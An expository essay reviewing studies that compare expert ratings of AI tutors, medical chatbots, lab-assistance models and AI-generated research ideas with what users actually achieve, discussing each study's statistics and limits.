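How quickly a student fixes an error does not show whether they will avoid it next time. Pankiewicz and Baker (2024), in *Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance*, studied this with 97 beginners at a Polish university, 49 of whom could get hints from GPT-4. Each hint explained the error, described the fix and stated the underlying rule, such as that every statement in C# must end with a semicolon. These students could get hints only for the first half of the problems in each module. Of the 25 students who rated the hints, 56% generally found them very or extremely useful.

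While hints were available, the group that received them made some of the six most common errors more often than the control group and others less often. In the second half of each module, when hints were no longer available, the same group did better than the control group on five of the six. The exception was an error in converting one type of data to another, which takes more understanding to avoid than a missing semicolon.

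An evaluator who looked only at the period when hints were available would have underrated them. The comparison is weak, though, because Pankiewicz and Baker describe the differences from charts, without significance tests, and only 61 of the 97 beginners submitted any work.

Other results from the same period also conflict. *Enhancing Programming Error Messages in Real Time with Generative AI* (Kimmel, Gipson and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which students with GPT-4's feedback repeated an error 23% less often and needed 36% fewer attempts to resolve it. Kimmel and colleagues expected a similar benefit when they added GPT-4's feedback to one assignment at a Texas university, but the 42 students who attempted it submitted an average of 6.4 times, more than in any of the previous ten years.

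The researchers' instructions to GPT-4 may be part of the reason. To stop it from solving the problem, they told it not to give answers, code or even straightforward instructions. Eight of the nine students who answered a follow-up survey complained that the feedback was vague. GPT-4 told one student to check "the loop" in a program that had two. The rise in submissions is ambiguous, however, because each submission also produced new feedback, and some students may have resubmitted just to get more.

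All four experiments used 2023 versions of GPT-4. A current model could probably write a short message in Santos's style, so the results are better evidence of the limits of accuracy ratings than of what AI can do now.

### Ten thousand submissions at Berkeley

Recent rubrics for AI tutors cover many aspects of teaching besides accuracy. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared an eight-criterion rubric for AI tutor feedback with what students did after reading the feedback. They analysed 10,235 submissions from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Whenever a student's program failed a test, an AI tutor gave feedback and the student could try again.

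The course used one tutor in autumn 2024 and another in autumn 2025. Both ran on GPT-4, but the later one first checked a list written by instructors for likely misconceptions. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, scored every message on the eight criteria.

To measure what students did, GPT-4.1 also compared each program with the student's next version. It decided which sentences of the feedback had influenced the changes and whether the student had applied them correctly. This gave two scores:

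use = sentences that influenced the changes ÷ all sentences in the message

success = sentences applied correctly ÷ sentences that influenced the changes.

If a student acts on three of four sentences and gets two of them right, use is 75% and success is 67%.

| | 2024 tutor | 2025 tutor |
|---|---|---|
| *Messages that met each teaching criterion* | | |
| Recognises a mistake | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Locates the mistake | 90.0% | 95.8% |
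| Does not reveal the answer | 94.0% | 99.7% |
| Gives correct, relevant guidance | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| Makes the next step clear | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| Fits the student's earlier work | 95.6% | 98.7% |
| Has an encouraging or neutral tone | 100% | 100% |
| Sounds natural | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| *What students did, averages on five assignments* | | |
| Use | 64% to 74% | 81% to 86% |
| Success | 26% to 60% | 52% to 56% |

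The later tutor scored higher on most criteria, and students used more of its feedback on every assignment. Success rose clearly on the first two assignments, did not change significantly on the third and fifth, and fell slightly on the fourth.

Niousha and colleagues also compared messages from the same tutor. For every criterion they could test, messages that met it had higher average use than messages that did not, but success differed much less. They conclude that teaching quality mainly affects which feedback students act on and has little effect on whether they succeed.

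The first half of that conclusion may be partly an artefact, because students also saw which automatic tests their program had failed. If the tutor correctly writes that a loop stops too early, but the student has already worked this out from the tests, the next version will fix the loop. The judge will then probably count the tutor's sentence as used even if the student never read it. So feedback that locates the real mistake will match the student's next change more often than feedback that points to the wrong place. Niousha and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure this match, not whether students read the feedback.

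The same model also scored both the feedback and its use, so any quirk in how it processes a message could affect both scores. Two people checked its scores on only 20 interactions. On the teaching criteria, agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.65 between the model and one person, 0.44 between the model and the other, and 0.76 between the two people. No expert rated the full set of messages, so the study is only indirect evidence about expert ratings.

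Another problem with comparing the tutors is that different students took the course each year. The later students may have been better prepared or had more practice with AI tools. To remove this problem, Niousha and colleagues plan to randomly assign students to the two tutors in the same semester.

### Does use predict helpfulness better than quality does?

Students could rate each message on a five-point scale and did so for about 38% of submissions. Niousha and colleagues used these ratings to test which scores best predicted whether a student found the feedback helpful. They report that use and success were more strongly associated with helpfulness than the teaching criteria were.

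Their own figures give this claim little support. They measured each model's fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the predictors add nothing and approaches 1 if they predict almost perfectly. It was 0.0048 for the teaching criteria, 0.0047 for use and success, and 0.0064 for everything together. Both kinds of score therefore predict almost nothing about whether a student will call a message helpful, and there is little difference between them. All three models also include the message's tutor as a predictor, so the scores themselves may contribute even less.

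The evidence partly supports the claim. Use and success were both clearly significant, and a model with two predictors fit as well as one with seven. But one teaching criterion, correct and relevant guidance, was also significant. It multiplied the odds of a "helpful" rating by about 1.6, similar to the factor of about 1.5 for using all of a message rather than none.

The scale's wording may also have favoured use and success. The top rating meant the feedback was helpful and the student had fixed everything, and the next meant it was helpful but some faults remained. A student who had applied the advice correctly had an obvious reason to choose the top rating. Even a strong link to these ratings would not have shown that students learned more.

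### Answers that raise success without teaching

One criterion was negatively related to student success. Feedback that revealed the answer counted as bad teaching, but students applied it correctly more often. With the 2024 tutor, average success was 67.8% for messages that gave away the answer and 50.9% for the rest. With the 2025 tutor, the figures were 79.4% and 53.0%, although only about 25 of that tutor's messages gave away the answer, judging by the published percentages.

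Niousha and colleagues suspect that students copied the answers. If so, a developer who tuned a tutor to raise immediate success would produce one that solves students' homework. The students in Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting's study, who could copy and paste from ChatGPT, also solved more exercises without clearly learning more. An expert who rates a tutor lower for giving answers is predicting how students will do later without help, so a measure of immediate success cannot show that the expert is wrong.

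The Berkeley data cannot show that the expert is right either, because nobody tested what the students had learned. The effect of revealing an answer probably also depends on what comes with it. Pankiewicz and Baker's hints included both the exact fix for an error and the rule behind it, and students who received them later made most types of error less often when working without hints. A student who has to work out every step may learn more from the effort, or may give up.

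The useful test is the next problem, which the student has to solve alone. Several recent evaluations of AI tutors have used one.

### Tutors who approved every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team at Google and the maths platform Eedi, 2025) reports the strictest expert check on an AI tutor, from a trial in five British secondary schools. LearnLM is a version of Gemini that Google trained further for teaching. Seventeen experienced teachers read each message it drafted and could approve, edit or replace it before the student saw it. They were told to send only what they would be happy to send as their own.

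The teachers approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% counting those in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. A later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

The trial included 165 students aged 13 to 15. When students in one group answered the first question of a unit incorrectly, they received a pre-written hint. In the other group, the platform randomly chose between a chat with a human tutor and a teacher-supervised chat with LearnLM.

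| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on a second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered any later question in the unit correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Answered the first question of the next unit correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the transfer test, since the next unit covers a new topic that builds on the previous one. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The team puts the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%, though a small disadvantage is also possible. The uncertainty may be greater than the interval shows, because the 704 results for the two kinds of tutoring came from at most 74 students. The team describes no adjustment for repeated results from the same student other than accounting for the student's earlier performance.

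The students' results are consistent with the teachers' approval of LearnLM's messages. Students did no worse with LearnLM than with human tutors, though they could easily have done worse if the approval had been worthless. But the trial cannot show whether approved messages worked better than rejected ones, because students never saw the rejected drafts. It also tested LearnLM and a teacher together, so it is weaker evidence about LearnLM alone.

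The most common reason for the tutors' edits was the pace of the conversation (44.3% of cases). LearnLM often kept asking students to explain their reasoning after they had found the answer and wanted to move on. The tutors thought its questions were good, and several said they had learned from them. A tutor who rated the same questions without seeing the student's replies might have approved all of them, because only the replies showed when the student had been asked too many.

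### Learn Your Way

Google also collected both expert ratings and student results for Learn Your Way, a program that rewrites a textbook chapter to suit a student's school year and interests, and adds quizzes, slides, diagrams and a recorded lesson. *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team, reports teaching experts' ratings of material made from ten textbook sections on subjects from physics to sociology. Three experts scored each component 1 for "agree", 0.5 for "partial" and 0 for "disagree" on criteria such as accuracy, coverage and support for active learning.

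The program as a whole averaged over 0.90 on every criterion. The illustrations scored lowest among the components. Slides without narration scored lowest for engagement, and adding narration raised their score considerably.

In the trial, 60 students aged 15 to 18 from the Chicago area studied a chapter on brain development in adolescence. The researchers randomly gave half of them Learn Your Way and the other half the original chapter as a PDF. Students with Learn Your Way averaged 9.2 out of 12 on a test immediately afterwards, compared with 8.2 for those with the PDF. Three to seven days later, they averaged 4.7 out of 6 on a shorter test, compared with 4.0. *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues, 2025) reports the results in more detail.

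Both differences were significant (p = 0.029 and p = 0.03), but only because Heldreth and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect a benefit but not a harm. With ordinary two-sided tests, both p-values would be about 0.06. The delayed test is a strength, since few studies in this field have one.

The cause of the benefit is less clear. Students averaged 31 minutes with Learn Your Way and 22 minutes with the PDF. Heldreth and colleagues found no significant relation between study time and scores within either group, but 30 students per group is too few to rule one out. Everyone with Learn Your Way also took quizzes with feedback, and nobody with the PDF did. Answering questions is good practice for a test, so a PDF with a few human-written quizzes might have worked just as well.

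The chapter used in the trial was also not one of the ten texts in the published expert evaluation. The experts did not rate the plain textbook either, so the difference in scores cannot be compared with a difference in ratings. The trial cannot show whether the better-rated components helped more, because only 6 of the 30 students opened the audio lesson, only 4 opened the narrated slides, and 12 used nothing beyond the rewritten text and its quizzes. The results are consistent with both the experts' high opinion of the program and a much lower one.

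A smaller study from China comes closer to a direct comparison. Lim, Zhang-Li and colleagues (2025) built PAGE, which adds examples to university lessons based on each student's subject and interests. Five teaching experts ranked lesson texts without knowing who or what had written them. The rankings, converted to scores, averaged 82.4 for PAGE's texts and 45.5 for the human-written originals. The researchers then randomly assigned 40 students to read either PAGE's version or the original, and the PAGE group scored higher on a test.

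Here the expert ratings and the student results covered the same two kinds of lesson, and students did better with the kind that experts rated higher. But with only two kinds, a random guess would have picked the better one half the time. Students were also tested only immediately after the lesson.

### What Khan Academy learned from live experiments

A developer that changes its tutor every few weeks can make many such comparisons. Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons, has run an AI tutor called Khanmigo since 2023. In *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026) describe how they decide whether a change has improved Khanmigo.

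For practice exercises, Udeshi and colleagues mainly measure *next-item correctness*, which is whether a student who has used Khanmigo gets the next question in the exercise right without its help. They also use LLM judges to rate the conversations. One rates whether Khanmigo gave away the final answer, and another rates *cognitive engagement*, meaning whether the student explains or reasons instead of just asking for the answer. Udeshi and colleagues checked the judges against human experts and correct the results for the judges' known error rates.

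Khan Academy tests changes to its tutor on stored conversations before releasing them. It used to rely on these offline tests to improve the tutor, but now uses them mainly to catch obvious failures. The tests cover only one reply at a time, so developers can't see how the student would respond. They also used only about a hundred cases. Scores quickly rose above 80%, and any further gain was too small to detect.

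The live experiments randomly assign conversations to the old or the new version for a week or two. The table shows six of the changes and, for each, the effects that Udeshi and colleagues list as significant. A dash means they list no significant effect.

| Change to the tutor | Gives away the answer | Cognitive engagement | Next item correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less guidance from the program that checks the maths | −85.5% | −18.1% | – |
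| Tutor knows how well the student has mastered the skill | −55.2% | – | – |
| Newer model (GPT-4.1) writes the replies | −96.7% | – | – |
| Newer model (GPT-4.1) checks the maths | – | +19.3% | +3.4% |
| Tutor knows which earlier skills the student lacks, and gives a worked example | – | – | +2.7% |
| Tutor knows the student's recent attempts | – | – | +3.4% |

The three changes that most reduced the tutor's answer-giving had no listed effect on how students did on the next question. Only three other changes improved students' results on that question, and none of them had a listed effect on answer-giving. When GPT-4.1 took over the replies, a teacher rating the tutor on whether it withheld answers would have seen a very large improvement, but students did not do detectably better on their own.

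Giving away answers could still do harm. The gains on the next question were only about 3%, with margins of error almost as large, and for the last change the margin was larger than the gain. An equally small benefit from withholding answers could have gone unnoticed. The next question also comes in the same session, so results on it would not show a benefit that appears weeks later. Most experiments assigned conversations, rather than students, to each version, so the same student could learn from both, which would hide a lasting difference between them.

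The measure also leaves out students who ask Khanmigo for help again on the next question. If a stricter tutor leads more struggling students to ask again, the students still counted will be stronger on average, and the score may rise even though nobody has learned more. A more generous tutor could have the opposite effect. Reporting how many students tried the next question alone would help show whether this happens.

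When Udeshi and colleagues made Khanmigo less willing to reveal answers, some students soon found new ways to get it to reveal them, and part of the improvement disappeared. A rating of the tutor's behaviour in its first week may therefore be too favourable a month later.

Khan Academy ran more than 40 experiments in five months. Each one that recorded both how often the tutor gave away answers and how often students got the next item right provides one data point for estimating whether changes in the two measures go together across experiments. The six in the table are too few for that estimate, and Udeshi and colleagues chose them because they had changed at least one measure. The full set, including the experiments in which nothing changed, could give the first good estimate of whether making a tutor behave better by experts' standards also makes its students do better.

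## Advice and plans that people have to carry out

A chatbot's advice is hard to rate beforehand because it depends on what each person types. A programming tutor works from the student's whole program, including the fault, but someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to decide which symptoms to mention, choose among the explanations it offers, and then act, perhaps by calling an ambulance or going to bed.

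### The Oxford medical study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people judge symptoms at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve. Their combined lists became the standard for scoring.

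Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 answers per group. In each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice.

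The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The experiment with people ran from August to October 2024, so all the results are for models from that year.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model alone, with the full scenario* | | | | |
| Named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
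| *Conversations with people* | | | | |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| *People's final answers* | | | | |
| Average number of relevant conditions named (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

The models alone named a relevant condition in an average of 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action in an average of 56.3% of cases, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them.

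The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). Bean and colleagues do not give the control group's percentage in their text, but these odds put it at no more than about 48%. The control group was also more likely to name a serious "red flag" condition. The groups did not differ significantly in the course of action they chose. Across all four groups, people chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

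The study scored chatbots' answers against a standard that doctors had set, then compared those scores with the results of people who used the same models. It is often cited as evidence against expert ratings, although nobody rated the answers themselves. The scores are related to expert ratings, since a doctor who read a model's answer to a full scenario would probably approve of the conditions it named. But the participants saw only what the model wrote in response to their own messages, not its answers to the full scenarios.

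A doctor would also have had less reason to approve of the models' advice on what to do, which was wrong in over 40% of cases. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and its users on this measure was not statistically significant. The very large gap was in naming conditions, and the scoring may exaggerate it. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalized, so longer lists had a better chance. People named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model answering alone may well have named more. Longer lists from the models don't explain why the control group did better than the chatbot users.

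People's opinions of chatbots did not match these results either. The GPT-4o group named fewer relevant conditions than the control group, but was more willing to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Where the information was lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from 95% when they had the full scenario, so some of the loss happened before the person received any useful advice. A larger loss came between the model's mention of a relevant condition and the person's final answer.

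Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what went wrong. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out some necessary information, and in seven of those, the person added more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

A chatbot's advice can change when a user leaves out a single detail. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario pointed to bleeding around the brain. The model advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. Bean and colleagues nevertheless present the different advice as inconsistency, since the messages were very similar.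 A better chatbot would have asked the first person whether the headache came on suddenly.

The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, they gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the person supplied more details. One model recommended the Australian emergency number to someone in the UK.

When a chatbot suggested the right condition, people often failed to pick it out. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. In people's final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Some correct suggestions would have been left out anyway, because people named fewer conditions than the chatbots did.

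Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest. Llama 3 performed best of the three alone, but GPT-4o's users named the most. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and three models are too few to measure a correlation across models, but these results don't suggest that the model that performed best alone also gave users the best results.

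### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often test medical chatbots with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's scores with its users' results. The exam scores were almost always higher and largely unrelated to users' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

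The lack of correlation is less conclusive than the difference in level. With only six questions on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain, a single question could move a score by 10 points or more. That much noise can hide a moderate correlation.

A seemingly more realistic test replaces the patient with a language model. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play someone without medical knowledge who consults a chatbot about one of the scenarios and then answers the same two questions. Across 300 of these conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, considerably better than real people did.

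The simulated patients were also much less varied than real people. Bean and colleagues ran ten simulated conversations for each combination of model and scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Real people given the same scenario disagree, partly because they notice and report different things.

The simulations did not predict well which scenarios people would find hard. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients were 10 percentage points more accurate at choosing an action in one scenario than in another, real people were only about 3 points more accurate. The relation was similar for Llama 3 and weaker for Command R+, and for both it could have been due to chance. Accuracy at naming conditions showed no sign of a positive relation for any model. An evaluator who relied on simulated patients would have thought the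 chatbots safer than they were and might have worked on the wrong scenarios.

### Newer models and better interfaces

Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024, so their results may not hold for newer ones. They expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but consider it unclear whether users of those models would do better too. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. A larger trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, compared a chatbot with ordinary internet search in 6,360 people. It finished in July 2025, before the 2026 models came out, and its results do not seem to have been published.

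More recent evidence mostly comes from tests without users. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's medical service. In more than half of the cases that doctors considered emergencies, the service recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to hospital at once. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect normal use, because the service is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and add context.

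The format of a test makes some difference to the results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared exam-style questions with messages written as a patient might write them. Five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the right level of care in 63.6% of cases with the exam format and 70.1% with the patient-style messages. So an exam can also underestimate a model's ability. But researchers wrote the messages, so the study cannot show what real patients would have left out or how they would have acted on the advice.

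The Oxford transcripts suggest that chatbots could help patients more by asking questions, as doctors do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors made a diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's account that matched the final one in 66 cases. If a chatbot took a history like this, patients would not need to know which symptoms matter.

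Google has built such a chatbot. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies with a total of 163 people who had health questions of their own. Participants valued being asked for more context, even if it delayed the answer for several turns. In a blinded, randomised comparison, they rated the version that asked for context as more helpful, relevant and tailored than an ordinary chatbot. These ratings measure perceived quality and don't show whether people make better decisions with the new version. The Oxford participants who used GPT-4o also thought well of chatbots.

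Users' own knowledge can also make a large difference. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 medical students, found that those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, 85.3% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were. These students had enough training to know which details to give a chatbot and to recognise a plausible answer. The cases were also difficult and in a specialist field, so a model had more room to help than with the common conditions in the Oxford scenarios.

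### Novices in a biology laboratory

Participants in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had to do practical work over eight weeks, whereas those in the medical studies only had to write down an answer. The trial addressed the worry that AI could give untrained people laboratory skills that someone could misuse. It also tested whether a model that scores highly on written biology tests is useful to a beginner.

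Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These were mainly from the first half of 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added about two weeks before the study ended. Participants worked on five tasks without human guidance, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed their work did not know which group anyone was in.

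The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no benefit on this measure, but with only nine successes it could not rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

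Other results point to a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference, 68.8% against 55.3%, narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the difference on that task was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they did not finish them.

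When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also lower the success rate slightly. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished the core tasks, which makes it weaker evidence than the main outcome.

Many people had expected a larger effect. The models had done better than experts on several written biology tests, and Hong and colleagues had chosen them partly for those scores. Before the results came out, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute also asked 77 people to predict the share of each group that would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts:

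| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual rates, perhaps because experts find it hard to imagine how a beginner fails. Yet their forecasts implied the smallest relative benefit from AI, about a third, while the superforecasters' forecasts implied a doubling. The trial's interval includes both figures, so it is unclear which was closer. However, a rough calculation from the published counts rules out an absolute increase of more than about seven percentage points, which is less than half of the 15 points that the median forecasts implied.

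These experts predicted an outcome but had not rated any of the models' advice, so the trial does not show whether highly rated advice worked better than poorly rated advice.

Between the second and the eighth week, people with AI became less convinced that it had helped them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have. A survey of the group without AI would therefore have increasingly overestimated AI's value. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource and reported similar effort and frustration on the workload questionnaire.

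AI can help beginners much more when the whole task is on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gave novices written biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They could submit a correct answer from the model without doing any laboratory work. The contrast is consistent with the idea that practical skill limits how much written advice can help a beginner, although the two studies also differed in tasks, participants and models.

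Results may differ with models released since 2025. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the laboratory trial, plans to repeat it, according to its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They had greatly overestimated the AI group's success the first time and may now have overcorrected.

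### Research ideas rated before and after the work

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tracked what happened when people used research ideas that experts had already rated, which neither the Oxford study nor the biology trial did with advice. The ideas came from the three researchers' earlier study in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text. Researchers in the field wrote some of them, and a program based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the rest. Other experts rated all the ideas without knowing which ones the program wrote.

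For the new study, 43 researchers chose topics they knew, and each received one idea at random from those topics without being told its source. Nineteen carried out an idea from a person and 24 one from the AI program. They could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. On average, they spent 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Four or five experts reviewed each project.

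The table shows the average scores, from 1 to 10, before and after the work.

| | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before people carried out the ideas, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four scales. Afterwards, they scored lower on all four. The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points, while the human ideas' scores barely changed except for the overall rating, which fell by 0.6. On every scale, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more.

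This is a direct test of experts' advance ratings because each idea has a score from before anyone tried it and one from after. The effectiveness scale is the most informative because the first raters had to guess whether a method would beat existing ones, while the later reviewers could look at the experimental results.

The outcome is still an expert's score, though, and the other scales leave more room for taste. The reviewers who scored the ideas after the work was done were also judging a finished paper, so a sloppy experiment could lower the score of a good idea. People also spent somewhat less time on the AI ideas (94 hours against 113). But reviewers gave both groups almost identical scores for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea, so poor execution probably doesn't explain much of the drop.

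The results show that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they were worse. Si and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups after the work when they counted each idea once. They found a significant difference on every scale except novelty when they treated each of the 181 reviews as independent. But reviews of the same project are not independent, so the first analysis is safer.

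A proposal can look better than the project it leads to. One AI idea called for native speakers and cultural experts to judge a model's answers, and an early rater thought their analysis could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea replaced them with an LLM judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Human evaluation was replaced in this way for six of the AI ideas and none of the human ideas. Excluding those six did not change the result.

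The early raters often said that their scores depended on the experiments working. One wrote that an idea was "pretty hard to predict" and would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Once there were results, reviewers considered them and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs.

### Could the raters pick out the better ideas?

Si and colleagues also checked whether the ideas that raters preferred within each group did better later. The correlations between the scores before and after the work were mostly close to zero:

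| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| Human ideas | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Under the bivariate normal model, even the correlation of 0.17 for the effectiveness of AI ideas would mean that the higher-rated of two such ideas is more effective only about 55% of the time. With 24 ideas, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54, so the ratings could still be useful. Noise in both sets of reviews would also have pulled the correlations towards zero.

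Experts rated the AI program's ideas above those of the human researchers, but that lead disappeared when people tried the ideas. Within each group, the ratings did little to predict which ideas would turn out better. This is stronger evidence against relying on expert ratings than the dance study provides, because the raters were experts in the right field, the people who tried the ideas received them at random, and there were 43 ideas to compare instead of three methods.

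However, the study covers only a narrow kind of advice. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, chosen so that one person could test them within three months. In this field, even the person who proposes a method often can't tell whether it will work until someone tests it. A nurse who checks a leaflet on measuring blood pressure can draw on far more existing knowledge to judge whether the instructions will work.

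A newer model might well write ideas that hold up better in practice, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the study with one. But a better model would not change the finding that the early ratings were no better at predicting which of the human researchers' ideas would prove effective.

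## Why ratings and results come apart, and what experts see that results miss

Si and colleagues' raters were experts in the right field, but their scores did little to predict which research ideas would work. Such failures have several possible causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. If experts cannot imagine a beginner's difficulties, the clinic should ask different people to rate its leaflets, but that will not help if nobody can judge a leaflet without watching a patient use it.

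### Steps that experts no longer notice

After years of practice, people do many steps of a task automatically and remember little of how they did them. They may then misjudge what beginners find hard, a problem that education researchers call the *expert blind spot*.

The best-known evidence comes from algebra. In *Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001), 105 teachers ranked maths problems by how hard students would find them. Each problem was either arithmetic or algebra, and was written as a story, a sentence about numbers or an equation. Students who had taken a year of algebra solved more than half of the problems written in words but fewer than 30% of the equations.

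The 39 high school teachers expected the opposite, that story problems would be harder than equations. They reasoned that an equation is "pure math", while a student has to translate a story into an equation before solving it. Their ranking was unrelated to the students' results (a rank correlation of 0). The 30 middle school teachers, who had studied less maths, ranked much more accurately, with a correlation of 0.733. If there were no ties, they put 13 of the 15 possible pairs in the right order.

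The two groups also taught children of different ages, so their knowledge of maths may not explain the whole difference. Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, studied 48 trainee secondary school teachers. Whatever their training programme, those with more advanced knowledge of maths were more likely to think that students must master equations before solving story problems.

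Knowledge of teaching seems to offset the problem. Nathan and colleagues describe Pamela Grossman's 1990 study of six English teachers, all of whom knew literature well. For an imaginary class of 14- and 15-year-olds, the three with teacher training chose mostly books written for teenagers (78%), while the three without it chose mostly classics (72%). Six teachers are too few to prove much, but the contrast suggests that a nurse who regularly explains home monitoring to patients will be a better judge of a leaflet than a heart specialist who doesn't.

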